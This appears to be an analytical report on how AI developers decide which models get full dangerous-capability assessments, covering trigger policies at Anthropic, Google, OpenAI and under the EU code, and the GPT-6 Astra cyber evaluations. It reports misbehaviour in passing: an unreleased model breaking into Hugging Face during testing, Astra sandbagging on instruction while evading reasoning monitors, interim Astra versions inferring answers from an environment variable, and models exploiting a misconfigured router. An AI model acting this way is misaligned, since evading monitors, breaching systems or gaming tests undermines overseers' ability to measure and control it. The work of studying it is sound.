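More questions also can't remove the uncertainty that arises when a test measures a different skill from the one that matters. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between 34 models' scores on the adaptive multiple-choice test and their scores on open-ended medical questions. They recommend the adaptive test for screening and monitoring, but not as a substitute for clinical validation. Suppose a benchmark had the same correlation with practical ability, both followed bell curves, and the capability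 threshold was one standard deviation above the average practical ability. A model known to be exactly average on the benchmark would still have about a 4% chance of being above the threshold. Extra benchmark questions wouldn't reduce that chance, so the developer would need a different kind of test, such as a trial in which people attempt the practical work with the model's help.

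## First-stage triggers for AI models

A developer can decide which models need a confirmatory assessment based on the amount of computation used in training, the passage of a set period of time, the model's general ability, or its score on an automated benchmark in the dangerous domain. Only the last of these requires testing for the dangerous capability. Most written policies combine two or more of these triggers because each kind misses different models.

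### Training compute

Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations it will take. A trigger based on this number takes almost no effort to apply and gives the developer months to book experts for the confirmatory assessment. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the developer can show otherwise, it must evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

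A trigger set at a fixed number of training operations becomes less sensitive as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, far below a trigger set at 10²⁵. The count also leaves out what a model gains after training from better tools or more time to work on each problem.

Anthropic tried to correct for efficiency in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by measuring progress in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods. Doubling both quadruples effective compute. A model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model.

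The trigger is defined in terms of effective compute, but Anthropic had to estimate this from automated tests, so errors in the tests affect the trigger. Suppose the score on a 200-question benchmark rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. A fourfold increase, which is two doublings, then puts the threshold 10 points above the last assessed model's score. With a standard error of 3.5 points, a model whose effective compute has actually increased sixfold still has about a one in five chance of scoring below the threshold. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

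This trigger measures change since the last confirmatory assessment, so its safety depends on how far below the capability threshold that assessment found the model to be. If the earlier model was more than a fourfold increase away from the threshold, its successor can't reach the threshold without reaching the trigger first. But if the earlier model was only a twofold increase away, a successor with a threefold gain would pass the threshold without triggering another assessment. Anthropic partly allowed for this by letting its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was barely below the threshold.

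How often the trigger fires depends on the pace of progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of ordinary progress in which computation and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, this would take less than four months. A trigger based only on a fourfold increase in raw computation would take 15 months to fire at the ordinary pace, and effective compute would have grown 16-fold by then.

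### Elapsed time

Version 2.2 also called for a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them directly.

A time limit takes no effort to check, and a poorly run test can't stop it from firing. It also applies to models already in use, which can become more capable as people find better ways to prompt them or connect them to tools. But it fires twice a year even if little has changed, and it can miss a model that improves suddenly between two dates. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so the time limit fires before the fourfold compute trigger. If it grew ninefold in six months, the compute trigger would fire first. Using both therefore protects against slow improvement after training as well as sudden jumps.

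Anthropic originally used a three-month interval between evaluations, which proved too short. In an October 2024 review on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, which gave staff time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic later explained that the three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

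The three days matter little, but the review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester takes the best of several attempts. Suppose a model solves each task in 10% of attempts. With ten independent attempts per task, it would solve about 65% of the tasks at least once. A trigger set at 50% would clear this model if it were scored on single attempts, but refer it for confirmatory assessment if it were scored on the best of ten.

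Anthropic thought that substantial under-elicitation was unlikely and that the lapses posed minimal risk. That is plausible for models far below the capability thresholds, where even a large underestimate wouldn't change the conclusion. The same judgment would be much less reassuring for a model close to a threshold.

The review also found a problem with the safety margin. The original policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which would have been wider than a fourfold gap between tests. In one domain, however, the evaluations were not designed to establish that buffer, and Anthropic said it could not predict buffers with confidence and had relied on rough predictions. The October 2024 version replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts of how further training and elicitation would affect the results. This more accurately reflected the state of the science, but it meant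 that nobody had shown a fourfold gap to be safe.

### General ability

Developers usually run general benchmarks on new models anyway, so using the scores as a trigger takes little extra work. METR's template also sets cutoffs on general benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, short factual questions, mathematics and programming.

Using several tests makes a developer less likely to underestimate a model with uneven abilities. For example, METR reports that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while GPT-4o scored 39.0%. But OpenAI built o1-mini for reasoning, and it was much better at mathematics, so a developer that tested it only on factual questions would have badly underestimated it.

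General benchmarks can still miss the risk from a specialized model. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences might fail every test of general knowledge and yet be useful to someone designing a pathogen. METR therefore adds the condition that the developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. A model that fails this condition goes on to the fuller measures, however low its benchmark scores are.

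Developers also judge general ability informally, and these judgments can be badly wrong. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since replaced that judgment with a rule that requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The original decision was about monitoring, not capability testing, but a trigger is supposed to prevent the same mistake of exempting a model that needs closer attention because of a quick estimate.

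A general-ability trigger is most useful to developers well behind the frontier, because their models rarely set it off. At the frontier, most new models are more capable than the last, so a fixed threshold would send nearly all of them to confirmatory assessment.

### Automated tests in the dangerous domain

A domain test is the most direct of the four triggers and the only one that can show that a generally capable model is weak at the dangerous task. METR suggests tests such as BioLP-Bench, in which a model looks for mistakes in laboratory protocols, and eyeballvul, in which it looks for security flaws in software.

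Models with greater general ability don't always score higher in a specific domain. On eyeballvul, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1% and the newer, generally stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.1%. The one-point difference may be due to chance, but a developer that tested only new models with better general scores could have overlooked the older one.

First-stage tests vary widely in how much work they take. A multiple-choice test can run overnight, but tests in which a model works with tools over many steps need much more preparation. For these, METR asks developers to try several sets of supporting software, train the model to use tools, and read transcripts for simple failures. The test can miss a dangerous model if developers skip this work, or if a model could cause harm without being able to do the task.

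Anthropic's original policy automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify stronger safeguards, and made that level a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing instead. By version 2.2 of the policy, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic considered a model below the checkpoint to be safely below both of its thresholds for automating AI research, and planned to test for the thresholds themselves once a model reached the checkpoint.

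### How Anthropic replaced its trigger

The trigger in version 2.2 was unusually firm. Anthropic would first do a preliminary assessment, and a model that had reached neither the fourfold gain nor the six-month limit needed no further testing. Any other model would get a comprehensive assessment, and Anthropic would decide on the result, ideally within about a month. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment of a model below both thresholds. This discretion could only add comprehensive assessments, so it could not cause a miss.

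Anthropic promised to run preliminary assessments "routinely" but did not say how often, so a model could cross either threshold some time before anyone checked.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, removed the preliminary assessment and both of its cutoffs. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.0, each report covered every publicly deployed model and any internal model that posed significant additional risk. If Anthropic released a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it had to publish a discussion of how that model changed the analysis. For an internal model, it had to publish this discussion within 30 days of determining that the reports had to cover the model.

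Versions 3.1 and 3.2 made no important change to these triggers. Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the rule for updates between reports. Anthropic used to compare a new model with those in the latest Risk Report. It now compares the model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in the system cards that accompany releases. A new model therefore has to exceed a higher baseline to trigger an update if a system card has already covered a strong model. This avoids repeated work, although the analysis in a system card may be less thorough than that in a Risk Report.

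Version 3.4, in July, allowed each report to describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes every six months, a model released just after one report's coverage date could go about seven months before a report covers it. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

The new arrangement is stronger in one respect, because no public model can avoid the Risk Report by scoring low on a quick test. Anthropic can analyse similar models together, so not every model gets a long examination of its own. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings runs to about 60 pages before its appendix. The section on models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2" is about a page long.

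The rule for individual models is weaker. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", with no numerical threshold, and the result is a published analysis rather than a prescribed set of tests. Anthropic (2026) said one aim of the rewrite was more transparency and accountability. Outsiders can check whether a Risk Report appears on time and read its reasoning, but they can't easily check whether a model released between reports should have had its own analysis.

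### Google's sequence of checks

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google gives every new frontier model a "critical capability assessment" before its first external release, with no first-stage test to decide whether one is needed. The exception is a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if a governance body accepts the remaining risk even assuming the model has a dangerous capability.

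Triggers matter for later versions of the same model. After a round of post-training, Google checks various versions for meaningful new abilities or material improvements. It considers each version's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run light forms of its "early warning evaluations", including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the version is still below the capability thresholds.

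A version requires a new critical capability assessment only if it has gained materially in capability and Google believes that the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. As with Sheffield's two conditions for recalling students, requiring both reduces the number of assessments but makes a miss more likely. The second condition is also hard to judge from evidence that takes little effort to gather, because it depends on how the gain might affect a detailed argument about risk.

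The critical capability assessment includes its own trigger, a set of "alert thresholds" that should warn Google if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. Google can base these thresholds on test results, expert opinion and other information, and the framework gives no numbers for them. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepares a response, which may include moving the alert threshold.

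Google sets a new frontier model's first external release as the deadline for assessing it. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so this deadline does little to address risks from internal use. Google says it manages risk throughout development, but it sets no equivalent deadline for internal deployment.

### OpenAI and the European code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes close to the two-stage design. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests with cutoffs that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its "deep dives" gather evidence that takes longer to collect, such as tests by human experts. After a high score, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee within OpenAI, can decide that the model has reached the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive because the evidence is unclear. Clear results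 in either direction can therefore skip the deep dive, and the committee judges case by case which results are clear.

OpenAI used a similar sequence for Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra after this finding. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had led the company to believe that Astra did meet the threshold. Pausing before confirmation limits the harm a dangerous model can do during the second stage.

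OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not appear to have published the replacement by early December. It still applied the existing framework to Astra in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described structured safety documentation that the company thought developers should be required to have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize these practices. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's precautions during research, internal use and public release.

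Company policies have also influenced regulations, including the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Companies can follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 1.2 of the code, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. These might be a date, an amount of computation, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model.

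The event leads only to the light test, whose results help determine whether the company needs to look further. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points. The code also requires a full risk assessment before a company puts the model on the market, so a new model needs one even if it scores low on a light test. As in Google's framework, the light tests mainly help detect changes between full assessments.

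### Which triggers bind the developer

The policies differ most in how much they leave to the developer's judgment when a model might need a full assessment.

| Policy | Published numerical cut? | Does crossing it require a full assessment? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's template** | Yes, once the developer fills in the blanks | Yes | The scores settle referral; a committee and an outside organisation judge the full assessment |
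| **Anthropic, version 2.2** | Yes, fourfold effective compute or six months | Yes | The cuts settle referral, and an officer can add models; the chief executive and that officer judge the result |
| **Anthropic, version 3.4** | Only the three-to-six-month interval | It requires a published risk analysis | Anthropic judges whether a model is significantly more capable; the same two executives approve Risk Reports |
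| **Google, version 3.1** | No | Yes for new frontier models; for later versions, only if both conditions hold | Google |
| **OpenAI, 2025 framework** | No | No, a deep dive is optional | The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leaders |
| **EU code** | No, companies set trigger points | Not always, but every new model needs one before sale | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |

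METR's template is the clearest two-stage design. If a model reaches any cutoff score, the fuller measures apply immediately, without anyone having to agree that the score is worrying. A named team tells this to the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation. The developer also publishes its models' scores, so outsiders can check that it followed the rule. It forecasts how much computation would take a model past the cutoffs, which gives it time to prepare the second stage.

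However, it is only a template, and METR warns that its fuller measures may be inadequate for companies developing the most advanced models. A developer could also fill in the template with thresholds so high that models rarely reach them.

A published threshold constrains a developer only if the method for measuring it is also fixed. Anthropic published the fourfold threshold but could change how it calculated effective compute, so an outsider could not have repeated the calculation. The six-month limit was less informative about danger but much easier to check. A crude trigger that anyone can verify may therefore be better for accountability than a more accurate one that only the developer can apply.

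Discretion is safest when it can only add referrals, as with Anthropic's officer under version 2.2. Google and OpenAI also use judgment to decide that a model needs no more testing. Their experts may avoid some false alarms by noticing that a benchmark has overstated a model's ability. But they may also be under pressure to release the model, and a mistaken clearance at this stage is hard to detect.

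### When every new model exceeds the cut

*Saturation* happens when every new model scores above a fixed threshold. The trigger then refers all the harmless models along with the dangerous ones, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. A referral therefore gives no information about whether a model is dangerous.

This can happen within a few generations. Take the 190 harmless models from the earlier example, and suppose that harmless models' scores follow a bell curve whose average rises by one standard deviation per generation, while the developer keeps the same cutoff. The extra ability raises their scores without making them dangerous.

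| Generation | Specificity of the trigger | Harmless models referred, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 70% | 57 |
| **Second** | 32% | 130 |
| **Third** | 7% | 177 |
| **Fourth** | 1% | 189 |

The reference scores in METR's template come from a period when model scores were rising quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA. Its o1-preview, released that September, scored 73.1%, not far below the human experts' 79%. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 20% and o1, released in December, scored 33%, compared with 38.4% for the average expert. A developer that had set its cutoffs midway between GPT-4o's scores and the experts' would have seen both exceeded before the end of the year. METR's example of a frontier is early 2024, so a developer that used cutoffs from that period today would probably refer any competitive new model for confirmatory assessment.

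In February 2026 Anthropic determined, at the later stage of testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a capability threshold set by the company, the ability to fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. But Anthropic also said that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. This suggests that a low score on a simple test could no longer settle the matter, since even the comprehensive assessment did so only with difficulty. It isn't direct evidence that a first-stage benchmark had saturated.

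Astra raises the same problem for cybersecurity. OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical, and Astra was the first model it placed at Critical. A test that OpenAI designed to detect the lower level, High, would presumably flag every later model with abilities similar to Astra's, but it would not show which ones deserved the closest examination.

Saturation causes false alarms in a trigger with a fixed cut, but it causes a trigger that measures improvement to miss real gains. Suppose the last assessed model answered 98% of a benchmark's questions correctly. A much stronger successor can gain at most two points, so the developer may conclude that little has changed and clear it. These misses are more dangerous than false alarms and harder to notice, because the trigger becomes less likely to fire as models improve. A time limit like Anthropic's six months is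 a useful backstop, since it doesn't depend on scores.

### Harder tests or a full assessment for every model

Saturation may mean that a test is too easy or that most new models need a full assessment. With the costs used earlier, a developer should refer any model whose chance of being dangerous is between about 1.6% and 59%. If every frontier model is in that range, a trigger should refer them all, even though this saves no work.

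Harder tests can restore some specificity if harmless models still fail them. Raising the cutoff on the old test works only while models' scores are well spread out. Once most scores are near 100%, the developer needs new questions. New tests also make it harder to commit to a cutoff in advance. When Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024, it said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. These are good reasons to update the tests, but a developer that changes the test and the cutoff together can unintentionally make a worrying result disappear. Running both tests on the same models for a while would show the effect of the change.

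The case for fully assessing every model becomes stronger as dangerous models become more common. With the same costs and the earlier trigger (98% sensitivity, 70% specificity), clearing a harmless model at the first stage saves 1.5 on average, while clearing a dangerous one adds an expected loss of 94, because the confirmatory assessment would probably have caught it.

If p is the share of models that are dangerous, the trigger is worth using as long as

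0.70 × 1.5 × (1 − p) > 0.02 × 94 × p

which holds until p reaches about 36%. Above that, the developer does better to assess every model, even though this trigger is quite accurate and has not saturated. If a miss costs 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to about 5%. A frontier developer that takes catastrophic risks seriously could therefore have good reason to abandon the first stage long before every model exceeds the cut.

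That calculation assumes that the confirmatory assessment remains as good when every model gets one. Anthropic's experience with the three-month schedule suggests that it may not, because frequent evaluations left less time for thorough ones. Of the ten dangerous models in the example, the two-stage procedure misses about 0.7 and a full assessment of every model misses 0.5. But if the extra work reduced the full assessment's sensitivity from 95% to below about 93%, assessing every model would miss more than the two-stage procedure. A developer that removes its trigger therefore needs to expand the second stage at the same time.

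Developers can limit the extra work by fully assessing each new frontier model and using triggers only for its variants, which is roughly Google's approach. There are fewer new frontier models than updated or smaller versions, and a version that differs little from a fully assessed model is much more suitable for quick clearance. METR similarly allows a developer to argue that a model lacks a capability by comparing its general ability with that of one that has already been fully evaluated.

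The comparison is weakest when the developer has given a variant specialized training. A smaller version with lower general scores could still be better at biology or hacking if its extra training was in that subject. The developer should at least run a fresh test of such a variant in that domain, with full elicitation, before relying on a related model's results.

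## Confirmatory assessment of AI models

A confirmatory assessment gives much better evidence than an overnight benchmark, but assessors can still miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

### Stronger elicitation

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score low because it declined to answer questions it knew the answers to. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. But 16 of the 22 marks Astra lost were for refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Counting those as correct raises the score to 90%, and excluding them raises it to about 86%, both above the warning level.

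OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows. A more direct method is to test a *helpful-only* version, a copy of the model without the usual training to refuse. OpenAI used one in its tests for the most serious biological capabilities, and it didn't always score higher than the ordinary model. When predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35. When ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version 0.45. The gaps are small and could be noise, but training a model not to refuse may change its other abilities. It therefore makes sense to test both versions and use the higher score.

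Tools and working time can matter as much as refusals. In its most demanding hacking tests, OpenAI gave Astra source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a problem). It asked the model to break into widely used, well-protected software through previously unreported flaws, known as *zero-days*. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser and found a way to gain higher privileges on an operating system within 12 hours.

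OpenAI's security experts supervised these tests but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. This restriction suits OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which concerns what a model can do without human help. Tests run this way would be a poor measure of the danger from a skilled criminal who uses the model as an assistant, because the criminal would steer the model away from dead ends.

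### Experts and human trials

Specialists can also tell when a success is less impressive than it looks. After Astra's browser attack, OpenAI's experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it did so in another 12 hours. If it had failed, the first result would have been close to a false alarm.

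SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has a test of evading biological screening. A helpful-only version of Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen get full marks on it. SecureBio's experts then identified possible problems with the method's efficiency and reliability, which an automated grader would not have recorded, so it remains unclear whether the method would work.

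The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is a controlled trial with novices, as in the opening example. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and the difference in success between the groups is the model's *uplift*. OpenAI says further laboratory studies of this kind could change its decision to treat Astra as "High" capability in biology, the level below Critical. That decision rests mainly on written tests. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of them, but two of those three may now be too easy to be informative.

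A small trial can easily miss a large effect. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a task without the model and 40% complete it with the model. A trial with 20 people in each group has only about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 80 people per group. If the task is so hard that the model raises the success rate only from 5% to 10%, an 80% chance takes about 435 people per group, even though the model still doubles the success rate.

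"No significant difference" is a bad reason to clear a model. If 4 of 20 people succeeded without the model and 6 of 20 with it, the difference would not be significant, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 17 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 37. A developer should clear the model only if the whole interval lies below the uplift it considers dangerous. Small trials will rarely meet that standard unless the model makes people noticeably worse at the task.

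### What real assessments involve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

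*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which the model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems, and has to take control of the Windows computers in the research division. AISI gives the model no guidance beyond that goal.

| Assessment in 2026 | Sample | Time taken by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 runs on one network, all successful | Median of 15.4 hours |
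| **AISI, GPT-6 Astra** | 11 completed runs on the same network, all successful | Median of 42.6 hours |
| **OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra against a browser** | One browser, in two versions | 29 hours, then 12 more |
| **OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra against an operating system** | One operating system | Under 12 hours |

The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the median price, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000, far less than the five months of specialist work spent building the test. Once a test like this exists, a developer therefore has little reason to save money by running it only once or stopping it early.

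GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so its true success rate there is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. But AISI tested only one network, so the runs are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others. Six runs on a second network would probably have been more informative than the last six on the first.

Outside testers often have much less time than AISI spent building Zero Energy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some assessments of other models have lasted more than 20 working days. A week is enough to run existing tests, but leaves little time to design new ones or investigate a surprising failure.

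### How the second stage can be wrong

Weak elicitation remains a problem even after weeks of work. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability. Flawed graders can also lower scores. On one hacking benchmark, OpenAI found that the public grading program did not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, so OpenAI had another AI agent examine each attempt.

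A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could avoid detection by systems monitoring its written reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag unprompted, but it does mean that a reasoning transcript with no signs of sandbagging is weak evidence that the model tried its best. If a model sandbagged in both stages, the confirmatory assessment would underestimate its ability for the same reason the trigger did.

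A *proxy task*, which stands in for something too dangerous to test, may not match the threat. OpenAI used four proxies to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology. One concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and another used modified viruses that could not reproduce. Astra stayed on the safe side of the warning level on all four, though one score was fairly close, at 0.53 against a level of 0.60. OpenAI says the warning levels for the three new tests were hard to choose, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

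OpenAI argues that the task in its human protein test is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder task. Like other prerequisite arguments, this one is weak because people may be able to bypass the prerequisite. Someone who can measure the effects of mutations in a laboratory may not need a model to predict them. If the trigger had given strong reasons for concern, it would be hard to justify clearing a model on these four tests alone.

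The second stage can produce false alarms too. OpenAI retired a protein test after finding that some interim versions of Astra had worked out from a variable name in the test environment how many correct answers each question had. Zero Energy had a more serious fault. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. A real company with an alert security team might have stopped the same attack.

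### When the two stages disagree

Suppose that a model gets a high trigger score but does poorly in the confirmatory assessment. The developer shouldn't simply believe the more expensive test. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous after the trigger, a clean confirmatory result multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by

(1 − Se2) / Sp2

where Se2 and Sp2 are the sensitivity and specificity of the confirmatory assessment on referred models. The table compares a strong assessment, with a sensitivity of 95%, and a weak one, with a sensitivity of 60%. Both have a specificity of 95%.

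| Probability of danger after the trigger | After a clean result from the strong assessment | After a clean result from the weak assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **15%** | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| **50%** | 5.0% | 30% |
| **80%** | 17% | 63% |

With the earlier losses of 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, a developer that has finished testing should clear a model if the probability that it is dangerous is below 9.1%. If the trigger left a 15% chance of danger, a negative result from either assessment is enough to clear the model. At 50% only the strong assessment is enough, and at 80% neither is. If the loss for a miss is 1,000, the limit falls to about 1%, and a negative result is enough only when it comes from the strong assessment and the trigger left a 15% chance.

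Developers rarely know these probabilities, but they can check whether the deep test could have found the danger. The best way is to run the same test on a model already known to have the capability. Until the two Astra models solved Zero Energy, a model's failure there was ambiguous, because the network might have been too hard for any model or impossible. Another model's failure is now better evidence that it lacks their ability, provided AISI gives it similar tools and time. Correcting the router would weaken this evidence, because nobody would know whether the Astra models could solve the corrected version.

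The developer also needs to explain the high trigger score and test the explanation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks based on known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then exploited a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI describes checking the score with a new version of the test, built from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two zero-days. The original score was probably inflated, but the warning was correct. Overruling the trigger would have been justified only if Astra had done badly on both the new flaws and the expert-led tests, despite having enough tools and time to succeed.

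### The Astra case

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only the goal.

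OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessment, so the trigger was more than an automated benchmark. It gave OpenAI a reason to act before the company knew whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

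Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. In explaining the decision, OpenAI cited the new version of ExploitBench and the expert-led attacks on the browser and operating system. The benchmark made it less likely that memorisation explained Astra's scores. The attacks showed that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in real, well-protected software, which is much closer to the first condition. But they covered only two targets, not "many", so OpenAI still had to judge whether the ability would extend to other systems.

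OpenAI's system card also includes an outside test by the security company Irregular, whose results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of Astra's browser attacks worked only because the test had disabled a protective layer.

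Irregular's results contradict the Critical rating less than they seem to. If the seven hardest challenges were independent, failing all of them would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. A success is also stronger evidence than a failure, which may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. Still, the rating depended on which second-stage test OpenAI gave more weight. If Irregular's had been the only one, OpenAI might reasonably have rated Astra below Critical.

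OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger safeguards. Almost three months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had solved the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

AISI's test added evidence about the second condition, since the models had to plan a whole attack from a single goal. It also came from a government body with no product to sell. But it could not have prevented a mistake in September, because GPT-6 Astra was already public when AISI ran it. AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November.

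### Restrictions while results are pending

A confirmatory assessment takes weeks, and the developer has to decide what people may do with the model in the meantime. If the harm from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted and the loss from restricting a harmless one both grow in proportion to the wait, its length cancels out, and temporary restrictions are worthwhile above the same 9.1% chance of danger as permanent ones. A model that the trigger refers with a 3% chance of danger should get the confirmatory assessment, but it doesn't need the full restrictions while it waits.

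That calculation probably leads to too little restriction, because a developer can lift a restriction at any time but cannot undo a theft of the model or an attack. A lighter restriction that gives most of the protection with a tenth of the burden is also worth using on models that are much less likely to be dangerous.

OpenAI's measures after 7 August varied with the activity. By 18 August, OpenAI was monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and evaluation. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computation it covered, which is substantial but much cheaper than stopping everything.

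OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A separate two-week pause in some frontier training had followed the Hugging Face breach, so it should not count as a response to the Astra finding. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The run restarted because the new security requirements were in place, not because testing had shown Astra to be safe. Lifting a restriction on that basis is sensible as long as the safeguards are strong enough for the worst result still possible.

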